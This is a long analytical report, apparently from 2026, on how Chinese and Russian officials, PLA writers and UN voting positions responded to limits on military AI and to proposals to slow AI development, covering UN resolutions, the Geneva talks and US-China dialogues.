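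Autonomous lethal warfare, one of the uses Anthropic refused, is close to what Jiang condemned. Six months later, *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's chief executive over his plan to slow AI down. Chinese officials and state media could support a limit that constrained the Pentagon and still denounce the company that set it when that company asked for limits on China.

Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, repeated the *Terminator* warning on 30 May. In Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, he complained that large AI models were playing a growing part in decisions about war. He said people must keep the final decision over weapons, and that China opposes developing or using lethal intelligent weapons "that lack human control". A weapon that picks its own targets might still count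 as under human control if an officer could call it off. China's papers to the UN give more detail on which weapons it opposes.

Jiang gave the same answer on 24 September, when a journalist asked about the American military's wide use of AI. His reply, reported by Sina Finance, called for human-led military AI, weapons under human control and international rules. Parts of it match, almost word for word, the summary of Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech that Jiang had given in July. The three statements from March to September therefore repeat one official position and are not independent pieces of evidence.

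### No reply to the slowdown proposals

The defence ministry does not seem to have replied to "Pacing the Frontier", the American employees' letter of 28 July, or to Amodei's September essay. Neither comes up in its reported answers of 30 July, 24 September, 6 November and 13 November. PLA Daily's long articles on AI that summer do not mention the letter either. There could be a reply in the ministry's August or October briefings, or in answers that Xinhua's briefing summaries may have left out.

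The 30 July briefing came two days after the letter. Xinhua reports that a journalist asked Jiang about claims that China was rallying developing countries behind its own rules for military AI in order to hold back American research. Chinese newspapers later accused Amodei of a similar motive, holding back Chinese research. Jiang did not address the alleged motive directly. He said China firmly opposed stretching the idea of national security, turning AI into a political tool or a weapon, and starting a new arms race in AI. Then he referred the journalist to Xi's speech. He did not propose slowing AI development, though opposing an arms race is compatible with wanting to.

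Defence Minister Dong Jun's speech at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing on 16 September looks more like a reply. Amodei had published his essay four days earlier, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him within a day, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Dong spoke to delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). He urged governments to hold security dialogues on AI and to "strengthen risk assessment, experience sharing and the establishment of rules and governance".

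Dong, China's defence minister, publicly asked for AI rules that week, but he was probably not answering Amodei. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* quotes him listing AI alongside outer space and the deep sea, which suggests a general speech about new areas of military competition. He does not mention the pace of AI development in the quoted passages.

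By November the subject had almost disappeared. In Xinhua's account of 6 November, AI came up only because bloggers had used it to fake military news. The spokesman, Chen Xi, also celebrated the first landing of a GJ-21 stealth drone on the ship *Sichuan* and said China was keeping up with military technology worldwide. A week later he answered a question about contacts between the two militaries, and Xinhua's account does not mention AI.

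The Chinese public could easily have heard about the proposals. The title of *美国AI发展开始退缩了吗* (2026), published on 7 August, translates as "Has American AI development started to retreat?" In September, *多家美国顶尖AI企业CEO呼吁放缓技术发展，全球AI概念股集体下挫* (2026) reported the executives' calls for a slowdown and the fall in AI shares that followed. Both appeared in the "military channel" of China.com, a commercial portal with no authority to speak for the PLA.

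The PLA's own news site can mislead in a similar way because it also reprints civilian statements. On 26 September, China Military Online reprinted a Xinhua report of a foreign ministry spokesperson's answer about Washington's decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The spokesperson respected the American wording and suggested further discussion.

The PLA's silence has ordinary explanations. Defence spokesmen mostly answer what journalists ask them, and the foreign ministry had already responded to Amodei. The proposals were also addressed to companies, not armies. Outsiders do not know which AI models the PLA uses, as The Straits Times notes, so they cannot easily estimate how much a slowdown at civilian laboratories would harm it. The PLA may have strong views that it prefers to keep private, but its silence is not evidence for or against a slowdown.

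### PLA Daily on speed and loss of control

PLA Daily wrote much more openly about the risks of AI. On 29 July it published *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), by Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua. The title compares AI to a legendary fast horse. The article was prompted by Xi's speech, in which he said he wanted the horse to run both fast and steadily, and not by the employees' letter of 28 July. It went online at 07:10 in Beijing, when it was still the evening of that day on the American east coast.

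Wen and Yang argue that AI safety is ultimately a technical problem that technical progress has to solve. They ask for more safety research, a dedicated AI law and automated systems to catch dangers early. Like Guo Jiakun in September, they do not say what should happen if safety work cannot keep up.

Three weeks later, the article *把握军事智能体建设规律* (2026), by Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao, went further. It covers military agents, which are AI systems that can identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions for themselves, and puts loss of control first among the risks. Kong, Chen and Sun write that an agent becomes less predictable as it becomes more autonomous, and that a misjudgement on a complicated battlefield could set off a catastrophic chain reaction. They also worry about who is responsible when an agent decides to kill, and about soldiers losing skills they would need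 if the machines failed.

Kong, Chen and Sun's conclusion is the closest any of these military texts comes to an opinion on pausing. They say it is wrong to ignore the risks but worse to stop eating for fear of choking, a common Chinese idiom for excessive caution. They want the PLA to build agents faster, with several "safety valves", rules on responsibility and humans in the loop.

The authors say a large network of agents can do far more than its members could separately, and they urge the PLA to exploit such emergent effects in swarms. But emergent behaviour is also hard to predict, which was their first worry. They do not explain how a safety valve would work on a swarm whose behaviour nobody foresaw, and they do not discuss nuclear weapons.

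The later article *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 2026) opens with an argument about winning, though its title sounds like a call for restraint. It argues that a technical lead does not turn into fighting power by itself, because muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. An October article, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), begins with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will. Officers who believe that will find it hard to imagine an army choosing not to adopt AI.

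*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, published on 3 December 2026, defends the role of the commander. It argues that algorithms calculate quickly and recognise patterns, but people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear the final responsibility. The Chinese Communist Party probably has its own reason to like this argument, since it expects its army to obey orders and an unpredictable weapon may not obey them.

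Chieh Chung, a Taiwanese defence researcher quoted in United Daily News' *共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢* (2026), said the PLA tested command tools built on large language models in battalion-level units in early 2026. According to Chieh, the PLA says a mature version could serve as a front-line commander's AI chief of staff. This fits the official line on human control, because a chief of staff advises and does not command, but it also gives a language model the kind of role in war decisions that Meng complained about in Singapore. Chieh is an outside observer, though, and Taiwan has good reason to assume the worst about the PLA.

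### What 59 journal articles said about the obstacles

Chinese defence specialists had doubts about military AI before the first pause letter. The best-known collection of these doubts is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Bresnick searched CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic publications, by keyword and used titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant results. Bresnick then read the remaining 130 articles on military AI, dated 2020 to 2022, in full. The study concentrates on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using the technology.

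Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers. Another 16 came from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. Their complaints were specific, and so were their remedies:

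| Obstacle | What authors complained about | What authors proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Nobody can fully explain or predict what the systems do, and operators could lose control of them | Caution and restrictions on deployment, according to individual authors |
| Data | Some records exist only on paper; China has not fought a war for over 40 years, and exercises are a poor substitute | Simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, help from commercial firms |
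| Network security | An enemy could corrupt training data or enter a network unnoticed | Networks that survive attacks and trust no user by default |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones | State funding, and large numbers of cheaper sensors |

The authors also criticised weak communications links, technical standards and testing. Bresnick notes that several of these problems would be familiar to the American military. United Daily News still listed the shortage of combat data among the PLA's difficulties in 2026.

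Another concern was that AI whose reasoning nobody can follow would be dangerous in nuclear command or early-warning systems. Some authors feared that cyber or autonomous weapons might cause a crisis by attacking nuclear forces or the systems that control them. Most authors cited thought that new technology could undermine strategic stability, for example by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races.

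Even so, they appear to have favoured building the weapons, because they saw AI as the PLA's best chance of beating a stronger opponent. The study shows that Chinese officers do worry about AI risk, contrary to the common Western view, but it doesn't show a group of them pushing to slow down, and nearly all the remedies in the table involve building something.

The sample has limits, most of which Bresnick points out. It includes only articles that discuss barriers, so the 59 cannot show how common such worries are among Chinese specialists. Authors outside the PLA may know little about secret programmes, and those inside may not be free to write about them. Self-censorship or state censorship could remove the sharpest criticism. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of a weakness. That is reasonable, but an author can recommend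 better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad.

The articles stop at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared and three months before the first pause letter, so they can't show what PLA authors think of today's language models or of any Western proposal to slow them down. But these authors were worrying about loss of control years before Xi's speech in Shanghai, so they were not simply repeating it. It is harder to rule out that the PLA Daily articles of 2026 were.

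### From an article to a policy

An officer may publish to persuade superiors, to train junior officers or to get money. In Bresnick's clearest example of writing to get money, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association wrote that domestic sensors were far behind foreign ones, and concluded that the state should fund companies that develop materials for sensors. That assessment may be correct, but the vice chairman had an interest in making the gap sound large. The December article in PLA Daily reads more like teaching, and the August article on agents is advocacy for a programme its authors want to speed up.

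An officer's opinion can be far from policy, as the American military shows. *美國軍事深陷AI迷局*, citing CBS, reports that an officer at a 2026 exercise in Morocco, where US forces tested a self-driving combat vehicle, said that they would never feel safe leaving their decisions to a computer. The same year, the Pentagon published a strategy for speeding up military AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to remove barriers to it. A Chinese analyst would have been badly wrong to read the officer's remark as a sign of American restraint.

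Russian officers may not share Chinese officers' worries, so their views need separate evidence. Russia's defence ministry publishes a professional journal for officers, *Military Thought*, whose articles need to be read with the same caution about motives. Putin's speech of November 2026 carries more weight than an article would, because he is supreme commander of the armed forces. In it, he both warned about military AI agents and set out plans for more Russian AI.

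Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up "intelligentization", its term for bringing AI and related technology into warfare, and China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 repeated this. When Bresnick wrote in 2024, the PLA had published no official guidance on how it meant to fight this kind of war, so outsiders had no doctrine to compare the articles with. Procurement notices and test rules are a better check on whether anyone acted on an officer's advice.

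Officers' distrust of their own systems could still lead to some restraint. A commander who fears that an AI weapon will fail or hit friendly troops has a reason to test it longer and keep a person in charge, whatever the Americans do. This restraint would probably weaken as the weapons became more reliable.

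## Votes, signatures and treaty positions

Votes and signatures are public and need less interpretation than speeches or articles in military journals. But they commit governments to little, because none of the declarations and General Assembly resolutions described here is legally binding. They are most useful for comparing governments, because many responded to the same text.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of rules for military AI. China signed some texts, abstained on others and did not vote against any of the resolutions on autonomous weapons or military AI. The United States supported the early, non-binding texts but began voting with Russia against the resolutions in 2025. Since then, limits on military AI can no longer be accurately described as Western proposals to which rivals respond.

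### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. Its "Call to Action" was short and general. Governments agreed that armed forces should use AI in line with international law, that people should remain responsible for what the systems do, and that states should share experience and draw up national rules. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. India attended but did not endorse it. The hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

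The next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with more detail on legal reviews of new weapons, testing, operator training and human involvement in the use of force. About 60 countries endorsed it, again including the United States. China sent a delegation, but neither China nor India endorsed the text. The South Korean hosts also did not invite Russia.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended signed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The declaration's principles were familiar, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. This time neither China nor the United States signed. Russia has signed none of the three texts.

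China's delegate in A Coruña was Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. According to the ministry's readout, Li endorsed human control over "relevant weapon systems" and compliance with humanitarian law, and supported the UN "in playing its due role". He also said China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces but would not enter an arms race. The readout does not explain why China declined to sign.

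Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, suggested some reasons, which Geopolitechs summarises. Jin thought "responsible use" was too vague and that the declaration did nothing to offset the lead of countries that started early. Jin also thought China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it. Jin added that limits on secret software are hard to verify, so China and the United States each fear that the other will cheat. These are a journalist's explanations, not the government's. But the remark about catching up is unusually frank, and the Kremlin gave the same reason for rejecting a pause in 2023.

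China endorsed the general text of 2023 but refused to endorse the two that followed. It may accept principles but resist detail, or it may dislike the forum, since American allies hosted all three summits. China probably did not object to the principles themselves, because it has put most of them in its own papers to the UN.

### The American declaration and Bletchley

The US government launched its Political Declaration on military AI at the summit in The Hague and published a revised version in November 2023. By November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states. China, Russia and India were not among them.

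The first version of the American declaration had a clause on keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped it. China affirmed that principle in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and each government included it in its own account of the meeting. China's decision not to sign the declaration therefore does not show that it rejected everything the Americans wanted. China had no part in drafting the declaration, and signing would have meant joining a group that the United States had set up and led.

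Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 dealt with civilian frontier AI. China, India, the United States, 25 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain did not invite Russia. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies in response.

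The declaration includes no pause, speed limit or ceiling on capability, so China's signature is not evidence that it would accept one. The signature does show that Beijing had formally accepted much of the Western scientists' diagnosis almost three years before foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated it in answer to questions about Amodei. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, China and India signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

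### General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly votes twice on disarmament resolutions. Its First Committee, in which every member state has a seat, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes, and news reports often mix them up. In 2025, the committee backed the resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly then backed it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

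The table gives Assembly votes, except for October 2026, when the committee voted. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the totals for autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the December 2025 totals and lists the states. The 2026 figures come from an AFP report, The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

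| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11, including China, Iran, Israel and North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15, including India and Israel |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
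| Autonomous weapons (committee) | 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia |
| Military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2: North Korea, Russia | 5 |
| Military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9: Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 |

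India moved in the opposite direction from the United States. It opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons and abstained on the next. By December 2025 the UN did not list it among the states that voted against or abstained.

The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026, possibly in part because the texts became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. In 2025 it called on states to finish the draft elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for the negotiations themselves.

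But the United States also opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange an exchange of views in Geneva. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said the text risked leading towards a system of global governance, which it called unwelcome and unhelpful. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, before Trump returned to office.

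American policy on a treaty changed much less. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, mainly blamed the United States for keeping a negotiating mandate out of the 2024 resolution. Its *Killer Robots* (2021) had named Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the states chiefly responsible for blocking treaty talks in Geneva. Under Biden, the United States opposed binding rules and promoted voluntary ones. Under Trump, it has also voted against resolutions that only continue the discussion.

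Nine states, including Russia, the United States, Britain and France but not China, voted against the resolution demanding that people keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had publicly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes are not evidence that they want machines to decide. They may have objected to the form of the demand or to the resolution's references to eliminating nuclear weapons. Russia's vote is not enough to conclude that it wants machines to decide either.

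### China's ban on use

China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development, so Human Rights Watch listed it among the countries calling for new law with the note "on use only". An army could still build, test and stockpile these weapons under such a ban.

The definition narrows the proposal further. In a 2018 paper to the UN talks in Geneva, China gave five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

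- The weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop in ways that go beyond what people expected.

China's definition requires all five characteristics. A drone swarm that found and attacked targets on its own would fall outside it if an officer could call the swarm back, or if the drones could tell a tank from a school bus. In 2022 China made the same distinction more explicitly, separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have the five characteristics, from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them.

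Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked anything in its path, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. China's proposed ban would therefore barely restrict the PLA. It is still more than Russia has offered, because China accepts that there could be a binding prohibition, and other governments could try to widen the definition once negotiations began. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations as saying that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". China has not said what those conditions are, and de Roucy-Rochegonde considers the ambiguity deliberate.

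China submitted a broader paper on military AI in April 2025, in reply to the Assembly's request for governments' views. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, a phrase that defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin used against the United States eleven months later. It also calls for people to bear final responsibility, for "relevant weapon systems" to stay under human control, and for the UN to help build rules that most countries agree on.

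The paper's most concrete proposal is a system of testing and assessment, with stricter management for riskier uses of AI. Each country would write its own laws "based on their national conditions". The ministry also wants governments to reduce risks without hindering innovation. The ministry names no weapon that China would give up, does not say which systems are "relevant", and mentions neither inspections nor nuclear command. Both China and a Western government could accept nearly all of the paper without changing anything their militaries do.

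China's abstentions on autonomous weapons fit this position. Voting against would have contradicted its public support for a ban, but voting in favour would have meant endorsing an approach it did not write. The 2025 resolution on military AI did not pose this problem, and China almost certainly voted for it, since the UN does not list China as voting against or abstaining.

### Russia's case against new rules

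In November 2023, Russia explained its vote on a First Committee resolution about lethal autonomous weapons by arguing that work on these weapons should stay with the expert group in Geneva, which decides by consensus (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). It also objected that the resolution focused on the weapons' dangers and neglected their possible benefits.

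In its papers to the Geneva group, Russia has argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so no new law is necessary, and that states have not even agreed on how to define them. It has also argued that a machine could be more accurate than a tired, frightened or badly trained soldier, and so could spare civilians.

A more precise weapon can save lives, but Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objects in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) to letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies, a problem she thinks better technology cannot fix. She added that a court can hold a commander, but not a machine, accountable for breaking the law. Many governments that want a treaty would ban weapons that nobody can predict or control and regulate the others, which would leave room for accurate weapons.

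Russia's argument about the forum is weaker. The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, and a treaty without them would not cover the most advanced weapons, but the rule also gives Russia a veto. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses Russia, India, Israel and the United States of repeatedly using the rule to block treaty talks. By 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN had said he saw no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a report on a Russian regional news site. If that is Russia's settled view, changing the forum would not alter it.

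In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian resolution on the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reports that the vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, and that the text explicitly excludes military uses. China, India, Brazil, Egypt and Iran voted for the resolution. The full Assembly was due to hold the final vote in December.

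Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, presented the result as a victory over Western countries and corporations that want to dictate to everyone else (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). The opponents gave narrower reasons. The EU thought the text prejudged a separate UN process. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which gives the abstentions as 47).

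The resolution sets no limit on how powerful AI may become. It calls for wider access to the technology and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states, which suits Russia because it is well behind the leaders in AI. Moscow's support for the resolution is therefore weak evidence of whether Russia would accept a slowdown.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, including Russia, China, India and the United States. A group of government experts under a Dutch chair began drafting elements of a possible agreement in 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft good enough to start negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's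 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group's last session before the decisive conference went badly for supporters of strong rules. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours changing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. RBC-Ukraine is a news agency in a country at war with Russia, but it blames the Americans, who have supplied Ukraine with weapons, as much as the Russians.

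The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The ICRC wanted a binding text within a year. The United States offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

The conference agreed to spend two years drawing up an agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. Its president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a weaker one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, translates that word as "develop", while APR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) has "elaborate". Governments must draw up the text by consensus, so any state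 that could block binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Russia resisted most openly. It held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said the Russian delegation stalled deliberately and did not act in good faith. Some of the delay may have had little to do with weapons law, since Excélsior reported before the meeting that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. The diplomats said the American delegation, which also opposed a binding treaty, was looking for a statement that everyone could accept.

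Russia and the United States preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, according to the same account, while more than 100 states wanted new law. China and Iran were among those that voiced support for a new protocol or said they were open to one. On this question, China's position was closer than Britain's or France's to that of Brazil and Austria.

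It is hard to tell how firm China's support was. Three weeks earlier it had abstained on an Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, though it may just prefer the Geneva forum, where it can veto the result. Its support also carried little risk, because it knew that Russia and the United States would object. China's position would be clearer if those two dropped their objections and it had to accept or reject a definition wider than its own.

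### The Shanghai organisation

China has also set up its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, before the World AI Conference in the city, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy.

Western commentators soon called it a rival. Hajdari described it as a "rival governance body" and a parallel track led by China. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, said one could see it as China's answer to Pax Silica (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain, Australia and India.

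Xi said in his speech at the conference that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country, and that closer partnerships could prevent a "historical injustice". He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and said 30 countries would get access to a Chinese AI tool that warns of dangerous weather. He also attacked the "overstretching" of national security and countries that put their own security above that of others, a criticism plainly aimed at American export controls.

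Some of the evidence supports Xi's account. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the conference, which he would probably have avoided if he thought China was trying to replace the UN. China has also joined Western-led efforts, including the Bletchley summit and an American resolution on safe AI that the General Assembly adopted in March 2024. The United States backed a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries benefit from AI, which the Assembly adopted that July with the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti.

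Other facts fit the account less well. Chinese diplomats insist that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The General Assembly had already agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. If China wanted only a UN-centred system, it could have put its money and training places into these bodies. Instead, it founded a separate organisation in Shanghai and, according to Hajdari, is staffing it from Chinese ministries.

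The Shanghai organisation is a rival for influence, particularly among developing countries, but there is much less evidence that it is a rival to Western rules. Xi's specific offers in Shanghai were training, software and cooperation, none of which conflicts with the EU AI Act or the Bletchley Declaration. Pax Silica is a poor comparison here because it coordinates supply chains and does not make rules for AI developers. It would be more accurate to call the Shanghai organisation a rival to Western rules if it began to issue technical standards and its members adopted them instead of European ones.

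Premier Li Qiang suggested the organisation in July 2025, and its founding members signed before American laboratory employees published "Pacing the Frontier", so it was not created in response to the slowdown proposals of 2026 either.

The United States and China were further apart by September 2026, when the UN Security Council discussed AI. The American representative firmly rejected global governance of AI development, while China's called for limits and close cooperation for the sake of safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. CNews, a Russian technology site, only paraphrases the Chinese call for limits, and "limits" could mean safety rules of the kind China already has. The call falls well short of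 an offer to slow AI development.

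## What happened in talks between governments

Gregory Allen's 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, reports that the Pentagon twice asked China's military, the PLA, to discuss how to reduce the risks of military AI. Both times the PLA privately refused to allow the subject on the agenda. Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for AI.

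Allen said such talks might prevent, for example, a war that starts when a Chinese early-warning system using AI wrongly reports an American surprise attack and China strikes back. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, had recommended that the Pentagon talk with the Chinese military about AI's effect on crises.

There are good reasons to believe Allen. He put his name to the account, and his job gave him direct access to the exchange. Because the exchange was unclassified, former colleagues could have contradicted him openly. But he does not say when the refusals happened, which officers refused, or why. The US government had not acknowledged the refusals when he wrote. China does not seem to have confirmed them since, and neither side seems to have published any documents.

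The refusals are hard to interpret without the reasons for them. The PLA may have had no interest in limiting its AI, it may have wanted to hide how well or badly its systems worked, or it may have been avoiding the Pentagon for some unrelated reason. In the same years, PLA authors complained in Chinese journals about unpredictable software and poor data. Those problems gave the PLA a subject to discuss with the Pentagon, but also weaknesses it might want to conceal.

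Allen thought the PLA had little incentive to talk because the United States already published a lot about its safety work, and China won praise abroad for calling for dialogue without having to take part. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, had written in The New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI. Allen concluded that China was "the one refusing to talk". His conclusion fits the two requests he saw, but Chinese diplomats began to talk about AI two years later.

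### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. China's readout listed several other Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator and the science ministry, but not the defence ministry, so the talks did not show that the PLA had changed its position.

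In their readouts, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on their AI industry. Both governments described the discussion as constructive, but they announced no agreement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

The clearest case in these talks of China accepting a specific limit proposed by Western governments came when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments' readouts said that the two leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American arms control official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. China did so in Lima, though only alongside the United States.

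China probably gave up little by making this commitment, since the Communist Party keeps tight control of nuclear weapons and would hardly want to let a machine decide whether to use them. But the promise came from Xi, who commands the PLA, and not only from diplomats.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit AI in early-warning systems or provide for inspections. It would not prevent the accident that Allen feared, because a person could still order a strike after an AI system raised a false alarm and the person believed it.

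### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which reports his statement, gives no date or agenda for the dialogue.

The two governments' readouts also differed on the rest of the summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity". In the title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, for example, the White House promised results for American workers, farmers and industry.

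The agreement to hold a dialogue came two months before "Pacing the Frontier" and four months before Amodei's September essay, so neither can have caused it. Preparations were also under way before the letter appeared. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters first reported the planned talks on 21 July. Asia Times also reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. The commentators had no obvious way of knowing this, and the explanation flatters China.

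### Washington, September 2026

Economic officials did much of the preparation for the next summit. On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

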